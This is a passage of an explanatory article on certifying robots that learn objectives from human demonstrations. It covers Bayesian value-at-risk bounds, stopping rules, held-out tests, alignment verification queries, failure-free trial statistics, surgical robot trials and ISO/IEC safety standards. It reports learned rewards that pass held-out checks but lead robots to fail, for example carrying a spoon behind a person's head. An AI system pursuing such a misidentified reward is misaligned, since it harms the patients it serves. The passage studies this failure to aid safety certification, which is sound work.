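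The software works out the robot's policy loss under each sampled reward and sorts the losses from smallest to largest. With 1,000 samples, the 950th is an estimate of the value at risk at the 95% level, the loss that 95% of plausible rewards stay below. But the samples are random, so the 950th could easily be too low. To allow for this, the method moves up the list to position

⌈Nα + 1.645 √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉

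where N is the number of samples, α is the level, and the brackets mean rounding up. A normally distributed quantity has a 95% chance of being less than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean. With 1,000 samples and α at 0.95, the position is 950 + 11.3 − 0.5, which rounds up to 961. The 961st loss is therefore an upper bound on the value at risk, with 95% confidence.

The example of the two lifts is small enough to solve without sampling. Suppose the penalty on pressure, p, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the robot lifts slowly. The robot loses 1 − 4p if p is below a quarter and nothing otherwise. Before any demonstration, there is a 5% chance that p is below 0.05, so the value at risk at the 95% level is 0.8. Let c be 1, and suppose the nurse lifts slowly in every demonstration. The value at risk falls to 0.57 after one demonstration, 0.21 after two and zero after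 three.

In a figure like this, the 95% level refers to the plausible rewards, and the 95% confidence refers to sampling error, which more computing can reduce. Neither is a proportion of patients. Policy loss is an average over lifts, so a robot with a low bound may still drop someone occasionally. The value at risk also doesn't measure how large the losses are under the worst 5% of rewards. Brown and Niekum note that the same method would work with other measures, such as *conditional value at risk*, which averages the losses beyond the chosen level.

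The experiment tested the method on 200 random mazes, each nine squares by nine, with eight kinds of terrain whose penalties the software had to infer. Each demonstration was a perfect path of 100 steps. The table compares the average bounds on policy loss at the 95% value-at-risk level.

| Demonstrations | Value-at-risk bound | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
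| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

No policy in these mazes can lose more than 10, so the older bound is no use at all with so few demonstrations. The true loss was within the value-at-risk bound about 98% of the time. According to Brown and Niekum, the older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the 0.94 that their method reached with one. (The formula in their appendix gives about 11,800 for the same settings, which hardly affects the comparison.)

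In a driving simulator, the software received one demonstration of safe driving and had to rank three policies. The value-at-risk bound ranked them correctly, with values of 0.85 for a safe driver who kept to the right, 1.09 for one who ignored other cars and 2.44 for one who tried to hit them. A bound that compared feature totals and assumed the worst possible weights ranked the safe driver last. The safe driver favoured one lane while the demonstrator had used all of them, and collisions were too infrequent to outweigh that difference.

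The method also makes some use of ambiguity. On the ward with the oxygen hose, the sampled rewards will assign different penalties to crossing the hose, so the bound will be high for a robot that crosses it. In a similar example from Brown and Niekum, the software changed the policy step by step to reduce its value at risk, and the final policy avoided a type of square whose penalty one demonstration had left uncertain.

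### When to stop collecting demonstrations

Trinh and colleagues turned the bound into a stopping rule. After each demonstration, the robot recalculates the bound and asks for another demonstration if it is too high. Raw units of reward mean little to the person doing the teaching, so they divide the loss by the gap between the best policy and random behaviour:

normalised loss = (best value − robot's value) / (best value − value of acting at random)

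A threshold of 0.1 allows the robot to lose a tenth of that gap.

The Bayesian rule was tested against two simpler rules in four simulated tasks: grid mazes, motorway driving, landing a spacecraft, and guiding a robot to a goal around a pit of lava. One simpler rule stopped collecting demonstrations when the learned policy had not changed after several more, and the other stopped when the policy correctly predicted demonstrations that the software had set aside. The Bayesian rule was much better than the first at stopping only when the loss really was below the threshold, since a policy can stop changing just because the last few demonstrations were alike. The Bayesian rule was about as accurate as the second rule but needed fewer demonstrations.

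In the mazes and the driving task, however, each demonstration was a single state with the right action for it, and the rule typically needed demonstrations in about two-thirds of all the states. Letting the robot choose which state to ask about reduced that number by about 13%. A real lift has far too many states to demonstrate such a large share of them. In the two tasks with continuous states, each demonstration was a complete run, and the rule needed about six.

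The comparison with the million-demonstration bounds also favours the new rule in one respect. The table puts thresholds for normalised loss into formulas meant for raw units of reward, and in those units a tenth of the gap may be much more than 0.1. But each demonstration in the older bounds is a whole trajectory, which takes more work to collect.

Eleven people then taught simulated agents in the maze and driving tasks through a website, without knowing which rule was in use. With a threshold of 0.3, the Bayesian rule stopped after demonstrations in 22% of the states in the maze and 25% in the driving task, compared with 45% to 69% for the other rules. Participants rated the resulting policies 4.31 and 4.15 out of 5, slightly higher than those from the other rules, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants made mistakes in 14% of maze demonstrations and 8% of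 driving demonstrations. They still needed fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers, probably because they chose informative examples and the simulation chose states at random.

Using random behaviour as the baseline is a problem for a certifier. A robot that moved at random while holding a patient would drop almost everyone. If dropping patients were all that mattered, and the best policy never did it, a normalised loss of 0.1 could mean dropping about one patient in ten. The same paper offers an alternative that suits a hospital better, in which the robot must beat an existing policy by a chosen percentage. This threshold has a clear meaning if the hospital already accepts the existing policy as safe.

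### How far to trust the small numbers

The accuracy of the value-at-risk bound depends on the model of the expert, and c is the easiest part of that model to get wrong. Brown and Niekum tested the bound with a demonstrator who acted at random 20% of the time. Values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds. With c at 50, which assumes the expert is almost perfect, the software interpreted errors as preferences, and the bound was often below the true loss. A value of 50 is within the range of 25 to 500 that earlier researchers had used for expert demonstrators.

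The same thing can happen if the only recording is the nurse's hurried lift. The most probable weights then favour quick lifting, which has a true loss of 0.6 per lift. When c is 1, the value at risk is 2.1, high enough that the robot asks for more demonstrations. When c is 5, it is 0.25, less than half the true loss, and the robot might stop asking.

Trinh and colleagues found their rule fairly robust to mistakes in the demonstrations. It wrongly declared success less than 5% of the time until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. But a handful of recordings isn't enough to tell how error-prone a particular nurse is. Brown and Niekum mention a method for estimating c that an earlier group had applied to many demonstrations of differing quality, but they leave the small-sample case to future work.

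Repetition can create false confidence too. The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all recorded steps as if each step were independent evidence, so a nurse who holds one position for a hundred time steps appears to confirm the same preference a hundred times. Brown and Niekum removed duplicate state-action pairs for this reason. No two readings from a real robot are identical, so someone has to decide what counts as a duplicate.

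The prior matters most when there are few recordings. In the example with c at 1, one slow lift brought the value at risk down to 0.57. If the maker had instead assumed that p was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the same recording would have left it at 0.83. Brown and Niekum did not test other priors. They also drew the true rewards for their 200 mazes from the same uniform distribution they used as the prior, so the prior was correct by construction. The 98% success rate is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but a uniform prior may not match a real nurse's priorities.

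If features are missing, no number of demonstrations may be enough to guarantee performance. Syed and Schapire's theorem includes a term for the part of the reward that the features can't express. When γ is 0.95 and rewards are at most 1, a gap of 0.0025 in each state uses up the entire tolerance of 0.1. The Bayesian method has no such term, so if no feature measures pressure on the skin, its bound can fall to zero while the robot is bruising patients.

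The simulator can hide a loss in the same way, because the software calculates every loss using a model of what each action leads to. In the mannequin simulations, the wheelchair could not move, so a robot that leaned on it would register no loss from tipping it, even if the reward penalised tipping. More demonstrations would only raise the software's confidence.

A maker can at least show how much these choices matter by recalculating the bound with different values of c, priors and sets of features. If the bound passes the threshold under all of them, it deserves more weight than a bound calculated from one set of choices. If it passes only with c at 50, the certifier should ask how the maker knows that the expert is so consistent.

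### Choosing better demonstrations

Much recent work aims to get more information from each demonstration. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) use software to select the state in which the expert should act next, based on which state is expected to reveal most about where the current policy is going wrong. They proved an upper limit on the expected number of requests to the expert before the robot's loss is probably below ε, and say that it is the first such guarantee for this kind of learning with imperfect experts.

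On a 10-by-10 grid with two possible starting points, about 50 requests were enough to bring the true loss to zero. The theorem's limit is more than a trillion requests if the discount factor is 0.9 and each state offers four moves. The guarantee is open to the same doubts as the value-at-risk bound, because its "probably" also refers to the posterior and because the method assumes that the designers know the expert's consistency and the effects of every action.

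The learner can sometimes choose the whole environment for a demonstration as well as the starting point. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied experts who demonstrate the same task under different physical conditions, such as different masses or amounts of friction. Their software tries each available setting in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations in whichever setting would add the most information. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. If the designers misjudge how consistent the expert is, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

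Earlier results for a common form of inverse reinforcement learning showed that errors fall in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved that the gap between the expert's behaviour and the robot's, on a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, falls in proportion to 1/n. A maker therefore needs about ten times as many demonstrations to cut that gap to a tenth, rather than the hundred times implied by the earlier results. The squared error in the weights falls at the same rate, and when actions have predictable effects, no method can do substantially better.

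These rates apply only above a minimum number of demonstrations, which depends on how strongly the expert's behaviour responds to each weight. A nurse who starts at the corridor almost never goes near the oxygen hose, whatever weight the objective gives it, so the minimum for learning that weight would be very large. The theorem does not cover a certificate based on a handful of demonstrations.

Even with a convergence guarantee, more demonstrations may bring the estimate closer to the wrong reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives convergence rates for a reward that a least-squares rule picks from the many that fit the expert's behavior, and that reward need not be the expert's own.

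### Rewards that come already trained

A robot that learns a new task from five demonstrations often relies heavily on earlier training. Developers train a large network on recordings of many robots and tasks to estimate from video how well an attempt is going. The demonstrations then only have to adapt those estimates to the new task. The network acts as a prior over rewards, although nobody has written down the probability it gives each one.

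*Dream2Reward* (2026) surveys several such models. One, ReWiND, learns to measure progress from a few demonstrations and creates examples of failure by playing recordings backwards. Dream2Reward uses only successful demonstrations. It predicts how the scene should change next and scores the robot by how closely the real change matches its prediction. Neither approach requires recordings of real accidents, which is useful for patient lifting. But a lift played backwards looks more like a nurse gently lowering a patient onto the bed than a patient slipping.

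These models vary widely in how well they work in unfamiliar settings. *Robometer* (2026) reports that general models of images and text often give noisy or inconsistent rewards when developers use them without further training, while small models for a single task tend to rely on how their training scenes look. *RoboScape-R* (2025) reports that a learned reward module gave meaningless scores to a successful attempt in a scene outside its training data, while a reward based on a larger model of how scenes evolve still worked there.

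*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to supply the missing assumptions about what people want. The model compares behaviour the user preferred with behaviour they did not, and infers the intention behind the difference. The robot then treats a new situation like the training situation that is most similar in light of that intention. On four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this worked better than matching situations by appearance or by the meaning of words. A nurse could read and correct an intention stated in words, which is an advantage over a list of weights, but the intention is still the language model's guess.

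So someone has to vouch for the prior. The company that trained the network knows what data went into it but may never have considered patient lifting, while the robot's maker knows the task but may not have access to the data. Public benchmarks help a little. *RoboReward* (2026) evaluates 22 vision-language models as general-purpose rewards across a wide range of tasks and robots. But it scores each attempt only once, at the end, so a model that does well on it could still give full marks to a robot that squeezed a patient's ribs before seating them safely.

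The robot's maker is best placed to check the network, because the check is whether the network's scores match experts' judgments on this particular task. The maker could have nurses rate recordings of good and bad lifts of a mannequin, keep those ratings out of the training data, and compare them with the network's scores. It could also retrain the robot from the same five demonstrations with a different pre-trained network. If the retrained robot lifts differently, the demonstrations alone did not determine how to lift, and a certifier would need evidence about the network before accepting a guarantee that relied on it.

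## What can testing the finished machine show?

A bound on policy loss is only as reliable as its assumptions about the expert, the features and the simulator. Testing the finished machine requires fewer assumptions. A certifier can check the machine against recordings that the maker kept out of training, query its reward function to see which outcomes rank higher, or watch the machine do the job and count the failures.

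### Agreement with held-out demonstrations

The maker sets aside some of the demonstrations before training, then measures how well the learned reward or policy predicts what the experts did in them. Good agreement shows that the software has learned a pattern that extends beyond its training demonstrations. The test is quick and doesn't require running the robot. But the held-out demonstrations usually come from the same experts working in the same conditions, so agreement is weak evidence about situations the experts avoided.

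Suppose the nurse on the ward with the oxygen hose has the cautious reward, which gives −8 for the hose, and the robot has learned −1. The nurse never steps on the hose, so the average error in the learned reward is zero over the squares in the nurse's recordings. Yet a robot that starts at the doorway crosses the hose and earns 2 by the nurse's reward instead of 5, a policy loss of 3. If a few exploratory recordings are added, so that one recorded step in a thousand enters the hose square, the average error rises only to 0.007, while the loss is still 3.

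If the average error is ε and a situation makes up a share q of the data, the error in that situation can be as large as ε/q. Optimisation then makes a rare error common, because the robot heads for whatever the learned reward overrates. Comparing actions is a better test here than comparing scores, but only if someone thinks to start a held-out recording at the doorway, which would show the nurse turning left, past the desk.

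*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem in neural-network rewards. The software learned from comparisons between pairs of attempts rather than from demonstrations, using more than 52,000 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks. The researchers then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

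| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, most recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further back nearly always brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward therefore kept rising however far back the spoon moved, and the robot carried the spoon behind the person's head. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing robot above the successful one, so poor optimisation was not the cause.

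A learned reward can also train one policy successfully and then fail to train a new one from scratch. McKinney, Duan and colleagues point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that researchers mostly judge a reward by the policy trained alongside it, which can hide this failure. A maker who keeps the certified reward but retrains the policy should therefore test the robot again.

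Agreement with held-out demonstrations is no safer a guide to robots that learn by copying. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four types of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of picking up a ball and dropping it in a basket. Cowling then compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with the results of 930 attempts by a real robot arm. The comparison between types is uneven, because Cowling measured some errors over longer stretches of movement than others. The policies with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts, and in 96% of their attempts the arm never left its resting position. No held-out demonstration could have revealed this fault, because the person demonstrating always moved. When Cowling cut the idle moments at the start of each recording from the training data, successes rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70.

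A design with lower error can even behave more dangerously. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared designs for a surgical robot. As training adjusted more of the network that processes camera images, the error on held-out recordings fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated episodes in which an instrument strayed more than 10 mm from its entry port rose from 6% to 69%.

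They then stopped relying on average error and set pass marks in advance for particular events. On unseen recordings, the final policy had to detect when the jaws should close, and it could trigger the electric cutting current wrongly no more than 5% of the time. It triggered the current wrongly 1.9% of the time. For a patient-lifting robot, a certifier could similarly test how well the policy predicts when a nurse stops a lift. An average over thousands of routine movements would hide this.

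### Asking which outcomes the machine ranks higher

A short set of well-chosen questions can reveal more than many recordings. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) set out to design something like a driving test for robots. They call a robot exactly aligned with a person if, from every starting state, its policy does as well as the best possible policy, measured by that person's reward. The robot is approximately aligned if it never falls short by more than ε.

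In the example of the two lifts, one question is enough. The slow lift has one unit less progress than the quick lift and three units less pressure. A robot with weights w′ on progress and pressure ranks the slow lift higher if

w′ · (−1, −3) > 0

The nurse's weights of 0.6 and −0.4 give 0.6, so they pass. The robot that learned 0.8 and −0.2 gets −0.2 and fails. A robot whose reward is always zero also fails, because the result has to be greater than zero.

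For larger problems, the tester writes down an inequality like this in every state, for every pair of a best action and a worse one, then discards any that follow from the others. Brown and colleagues described a robot that must cross an island without entering the water. The tester needed only two questions: whether the robot ranks reaching the goal above crossing more ordinary squares, and whether it ranks ordinary squares above water. On the ward, one question, whether to cross the hose or go the long way round, would distinguish the indifferent reward from the cautious one.

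Passing a test proves exact alignment only under strict conditions. The tester must have the person's reward in explicit form. The robot must choose the best actions under its own reward, which must be a weighted sum of the same features as the person's. The tester must be able to query the robot's weights, rewards or values, or its ranking of whole sequences of behaviour. The proof then covers the environment for which the tester built the questions. If the tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given state, no test can be exact, because the robot might act differently the next time it is there.

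A certifier of a patient-lifting robot does not meet the first condition, because nobody has written down the nurse's reward. Brown and colleagues suggest inferring it from people's answers to questions about which behaviour they prefer, then using the result to generate a test. In a driving simulator, with a simulated person answering, the best tests separated aligned from misaligned rewards perfectly, and one of these tests had only six questions. With answers from real people, a pilot test was right 72% of the time. A certifier who used such a test would also face the problems of reward inference, because the reward used to grade the robot would itself be inferred.

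The condition that the machine chooses the best actions is also doubtful. A neural-network reward can rank two recorded lifts correctly while the policy that moves the arms fails to maximise it. A robot that only copies its demonstrations has no reward to query. Question sets are still a quick way to catch a bad objective early, for example after each update, before anyone spends weeks on physical trials.

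### How many trials without a failure?

Physical trials require no reward function and no list of features, only a definition of failure. Suppose the machine fails in a proportion p of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes the chance of a clean record 5%. At any higher failure rate, a clean record would be less likely than that. For large n the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean lifts, a certifier can be 95% confident that the robot fails less than about 3% of the time. A limit of one failure in 10,000 lifts requires about 30,000 clean lifts, which would take 208 days at one every ten minutes, day and night.

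The rule applies to hours of operation as well as trials. Safety standards often state targets in dangerous failures per hour. To show a rate below one per million hours, a maker needs about three million hours without a failure, or 342 years of continuous running. A hundred robots could finish in about three and a half years. If one failed once, the required total would rise to about 4.7 million hours.

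Two papers from 1993 showed how far testing falls short of verifying the strictest reliability targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

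They also asked whether engineers could fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. They fitted a trend to the failure rate of one program from an earlier experiment, which had fallen steeply as programmers removed six bugs. According to the trend, the program would need 23 bug fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability by less. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

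They added that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. This warning applies strongly to a learned policy because retraining can change the robot's behaviour in situations unrelated to the original failure, whereas a programmer can often confine a fix to a few lines of code.

Littlewood and Strigini also stress that trials predict reliability only if they are statistically representative of real use. Thirty thousand lifts of one mannequin from one bed provide very little evidence about how the machine will handle a patient who grabs the rail. The calculation also does not account for changes in the ward after the test.

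### Ways to shorten the test

A maker can combine trials with earlier evidence. If that evidence is worth m hours of failure-free running, the maker needs only 3,000,000 − m more. This treats the failure rate as having an exponential prior distribution with a mean of 1/m. But after a year of running without failure, 99.7% of the required hours would still have to come from the prior. The certificate would in effect depend almost entirely on the prior, and a robot with a newly learned objective has few predecessors to base one on. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining different kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not enough for the strictest targets. IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, recommends statistical testing but also recognises this difficulty, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

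Simulation can provide millions of trials, but a clean record puts an upper limit only on the failure rate in the simulator. Simulated trials can be easier than real ones, as Miller and colleagues' fixed wheelchair shows, but they can also be harder. The design that Yee and colleagues selected strayed too far from the entry port in 3 of 16 simulated episodes, but never in about 18 minutes of operating on a rabbit cadaver.

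Newer simulators learn from data how scenes change, and *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses one to evaluate surgical policies. When people label the results by hand, they are instructed to count an attempt as a failure if a physically impossible event affects the outcome. This sensible precaution works only for impossibilities that a viewer can see, and too little friction between a hand and a hospital gown might look normal. Simulation is most useful for finding failures and choosing between designs. Real trials can then concentrate on the situations where simulated robots failed.

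Another option is to run the tests faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that this can work for a system that receives inputs rarely and processes each one quickly. If a system receives one input a day and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, their one-in-a-billion target needs only about 1.3 years of testing. A controller that receives ten inputs a second would still need more than a million years. A patient-lifting robot is like that controller because it reacts to forces many times a second. Speeding up a physical lift would also change those forces.

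The most promising reply is to question the target. Littlewood and Strigini themselves suggested that a moderately dependable surgical robot might reduce risk, because human surgery is known to be failure-prone. If current practice injured one patient in every 1,000 lifts (an invented figure), about 3,000 lifts without an injury would show the robot is safer. The maker would need good data on current injuries among patients like those in the trial.

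### Surgical robots that learned by imitation

Surgical robots have produced some of the most impressive trials of learned behaviour, but the samples are very small. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a robot on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, none of which it had encountered in training. The robot clipped and cut the duct and artery without human intervention in all eight.

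According to the system's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), a high-level policy gives instructions in ordinary language, and a low-level policy turns them into movements. The high-level policy can also give corrections, such as telling the robot to move its left gripper. In one video, the robot starts to put a clip around both tubes, and a correction makes it clip only one.

The training data consisted of about 18,000 demonstrations, lasting about 20 hours in total and covering 17 short tasks on 34 pig gallbladders (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *ImitateCholec*). Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, repeated each task many times on the same organ, using clips that did not lock so that they could reuse the tissue. They also recorded recoveries from deliberately bad starting positions. The anatomy therefore varies much less than one might expect from the number of demonstrations.

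Eight successes in eight trials support a success rate above about 69% (the eighth root of 0.05), at one-sided 95% confidence. A robot that failed on three gallbladders in ten would still have a 6% chance of succeeding in all eight trials. High success rates are harder to achieve in long procedures because every step has to work. If failures were independent, a robot would need to succeed at each of the 17 tasks about 99.7% of the time to complete them all 95% of the time.

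Even the 69% applies only to gallbladders like the eight in the trial. Hansen and colleagues left about 10% of the organs out of the training data because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crosses the duct. If they selected the test organs the same way, the trial provides no evidence about patients with abnormal anatomy.

In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested abnormal gallbladders as a separate condition. They warn that a policy trained only on an artificial model may work well on that model but fail when the background or tissue looks different. Adding videos of real surgery to the training data substantially improved performance on real tissue.

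Yee and colleagues built a robot that removed the appendix from live rabbits. It learned from 849 demonstrations, totalling 135 minutes, recorded by sensors on a surgeon's hand-held instruments during operations on four rabbits. A single policy predicts short sequences of movement for both arms and controls the cutting current. By the standards of September 2026 it was an early step, because the surgeon positioned the instruments, told the robot which phase of the operation it was in, and could take over at any time. Software that the researchers built to recognise the phase from video agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time.

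The robot completed the operation in three of four new rabbits. In the fourth, the controller stopped an arm near its joint limits before the learned policy had acted, and the surgeon finished by hand. A certifier should count this as a failure to complete the task, because a hospital would be buying the whole machine. Three successes in four trials are compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%, at two-sided 95% confidence. Excluding the fourth rabbit because the policy never acted would give three successes in three trials and a one-sided 95% lower limit of 37%.

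The failure was not necessarily dangerous. All four rabbits survived the week of observation with no obvious abnormality, but with no serious harm in only four operations, the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious harm is still 53%. Measurements taken during the operations are more informative than this count. While the policy was in control, the instruments never strayed more than 0.84 mm from their entry points, well within the 5 mm at which the system would have aborted. The only readings above 5 mm that day came while a person was steering the robot remotely. Such a large margin is reassuring about ordinary operation, but it can't rule out a rare event of a different kind.

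Both robots copy actions without inferring a reward, but the same limits would apply to a robot that inferred one, because the calculation uses only the number of trials and failures. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review of research up to March 2026, also found few clinical studies among scattered simulations and single-task demonstrations.

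### Getting more from a small number of trials

When robots are tested in only a few trials, apparent differences between them are often due to chance. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, used 160 demonstrations to train four types of policy to grasp a surgeon's trailing thread. Each policy had 20 trials, and success rates ranged from 50% to 75%. The researchers describe this as a clear ordering, but Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts, gives a p-value of 0.19 for the difference between the best and worst policies. A gap that large could easily arise between two equally good policies.

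Yee and colleagues report such tests in simulation, with confidence intervals. They ran 16 episodes for each of 31 designs and chose the best, which completed the approach without a violation in 13 of its 16 episodes (81%, with an interval of 57% to 93%). Its score is probably too high, because choosing the best of 31 results favours lucky designs. A certifier should ask for fresh trials of the chosen design, with the number of trials and the definition of success fixed beforehand.

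Recording how each attempt failed also helps. Cowling recommends reporting separately how often the arm fails to start and how often it succeeds once it has started. For one type of policy, held-out error was almost unrelated to whether the arm started, but it predicted success well once the arm had started. The distinction matters even more for a patient-lifting robot, because stopping halfway leaves a patient in the air, which is worse than the inconvenience of not starting.

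Scoring mistakes also limit what testing can show. Cowling checked 1,340 results against camera recordings and corrected 27 (2%). If people score a safety trial with the same accuracy, their mistakes could outnumber the real failures of a robot that fails once in 1,000 lifts. Automatic measurements, such as the force on a mannequin's neck, would help.

Results for one trained model may not carry over to the next, even if the maker changes nothing on purpose. Cowling trained four copies of one policy on the same 200 demonstrations, with different random starting values. In ten attempts with each copy, the arm started 2, 3, 6 and 10 times, although the copies' held-out errors differed by only about 1%. A maker therefore has to test the exact model it intends to sell, and test again after retraining. If an update raised the success rate from 90% to 95%, the maker would need about 435 trials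 of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

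## What do robot safety standards require, and where does a learned objective fit?

Engineers would have to test a single machine for centuries to show that its protective stop fails less than once in a million hours. Instead, they calculate the stop's failure rate from the failure rates of its components, following standards for *functional safety*, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control systems and other protective measures working correctly. This calculation doesn't apply to a learned objective, which has no components that wear out, and the standards give a certifier little help in judging whether the objective is right.

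### From a hazard to a required level

The process starts with a risk assessment, for which the general machinery standard is ISO 12100, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The maker first sets the machine's limits, including what it is for and how much space it moves in. Within those limits, the maker identifies the hazards, estimates how severe and how likely the harm is, and reduces any risk that is too high. The maker does this first by changing the design, such as by padding the robot's arms, then by adding guards and protective devices, and finally by giving the user instructions.

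A protective device that relies on the control system performs a *safety function*. On the patient-lifting robot, a safety function might stop the arms and hold them still if the force on the patient's neck exceeds a limit.

The maker then works out how reliable that function must be. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of machine control systems, offers a chart for this, based on whether the injury could be serious, whether the person is exposed often or for long, and whether the person could avoid the harm once something goes wrong. A patient could suffer a serious neck injury, is in the robot's arms for the whole lift, and can't get away, so the chart gives *performance level* (PL) e, the highest of five. If the worst possible injury were a slight bruise, it would give PL c.

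IEC 61508, the general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs) instead. For functions in frequent or continuous use, each level on both scales corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to protect anyone.

| Dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 61508 |
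|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | PL a | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | PL b | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | PL d | SIL 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | PL e | SIL 3 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none | SIL 4 |

Suppose the protective stop needs a force sensor, a controller and a brake, with dangerous failure rates of 2, 3 and 4 per ten million hours (invented figures). The stop fails if any of them fails, so the rates add up to 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within PL d. If automatic self-tests catch 90% of these failures in time, the rate falls to 9 × 10⁻⁸, low enough for PL e. At that level, ISO 13849-1 also requires two redundant channels, so that one fault can't disable the stop.

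### Faults that have no failure rate

The calculation covers random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks after years of use. IEC 61508 separately treats *systematic failures*, which have a definite cause in the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation. Engineers can eliminate them only by changing that cause. If someone types 500 newtons into the specification instead of 50, the stop will fail to protect the patient at forces between the two, even if every relay works.

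IEC 61508 controls design mistakes by prescribing how engineers work. They have to write and review the requirements, trace each one to a test, follow coding rules, and have someone independent assess the result. Higher safety integrity levels (SILs) call for more rigorous techniques and, in general, a more independent assessor. A SIL 3 rating therefore combines a calculated hardware failure rate with a judgement that the development process was strict enough. It doesn't include a measured rate of design mistakes.

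A wrong learned objective is a systematic fault. The robot that learned a pressure penalty of 0.2 lifts too quickly every time, even when its hardware works perfectly, and will continue until someone changes the weights. The process that the standards prescribe for such faults, however, starts from a written requirement, which inverse reinforcement learning lacks. An assessor could still review how the maker recorded the demonstrations and computed the reward, and might catch a mislabelled recording. But even a procedure carried out without error can produce 0.2 if one of the few recordings comes from a busy night.

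### Industrial robots

The most detailed robot standard is ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that install robots in a workplace. Both parts have 2025 editions, which *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares with the 2011 editions.

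Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has an arm that weighs at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves at most 250 mm per second, and its safety functions need PL b or SIL 1. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is in Class II, and its safety functions need PL d or SIL 2. Holding up even the 15 kg mannequin takes about 147 newtons, so a patient-lifting robot would be in Class II if the standard applied to it.

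The standard doesn't apply, because Part 1 excludes healthcare robots and equipment for lifting people, and ISO's stated scope for Part 2 excludes "healthcare of a person". It is still worth studying because it sets out in detail what should happen when a robot's task changes.

Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that Part 2 applies to the whole *robot application*, which includes the robot's tool, its intended use, the objects it handles and the task program. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely work beside a robot depends on what it is doing. Suppose a robot hands people plastic cups, and a worker then teaches it to hand over screwdrivers instead. The arm, top speed and protective stop are the same, but the application is different, and a collision that was harmless with a cup might now blind someone.

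Integrators have to assess the risks of 22 kinds of task over the life of an installation, up from 10 in 2011. One of the 22 is changing the application. If they protect people by limiting the robot's force, they also have to measure the force and pressure of possible contacts. The standard gives limits for 29 regions of the body. While someone is teaching the robot in manual mode, it normally moves at no more than 250 mm per second, and only while the person holds a switch in its middle position. Letting go of the switch or clenching it stops the robot.

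All this is manageable in a factory that reprograms a robot a few times a year. If a robot learned a new task every afternoon, a competent person would have to review the risk assessment each time. The review would cover the path, the tool and the forces, but Hartmann and colleagues describe no step for checking whether the robot is pursuing the goal its teacher intended.

### Service robots and humanoids

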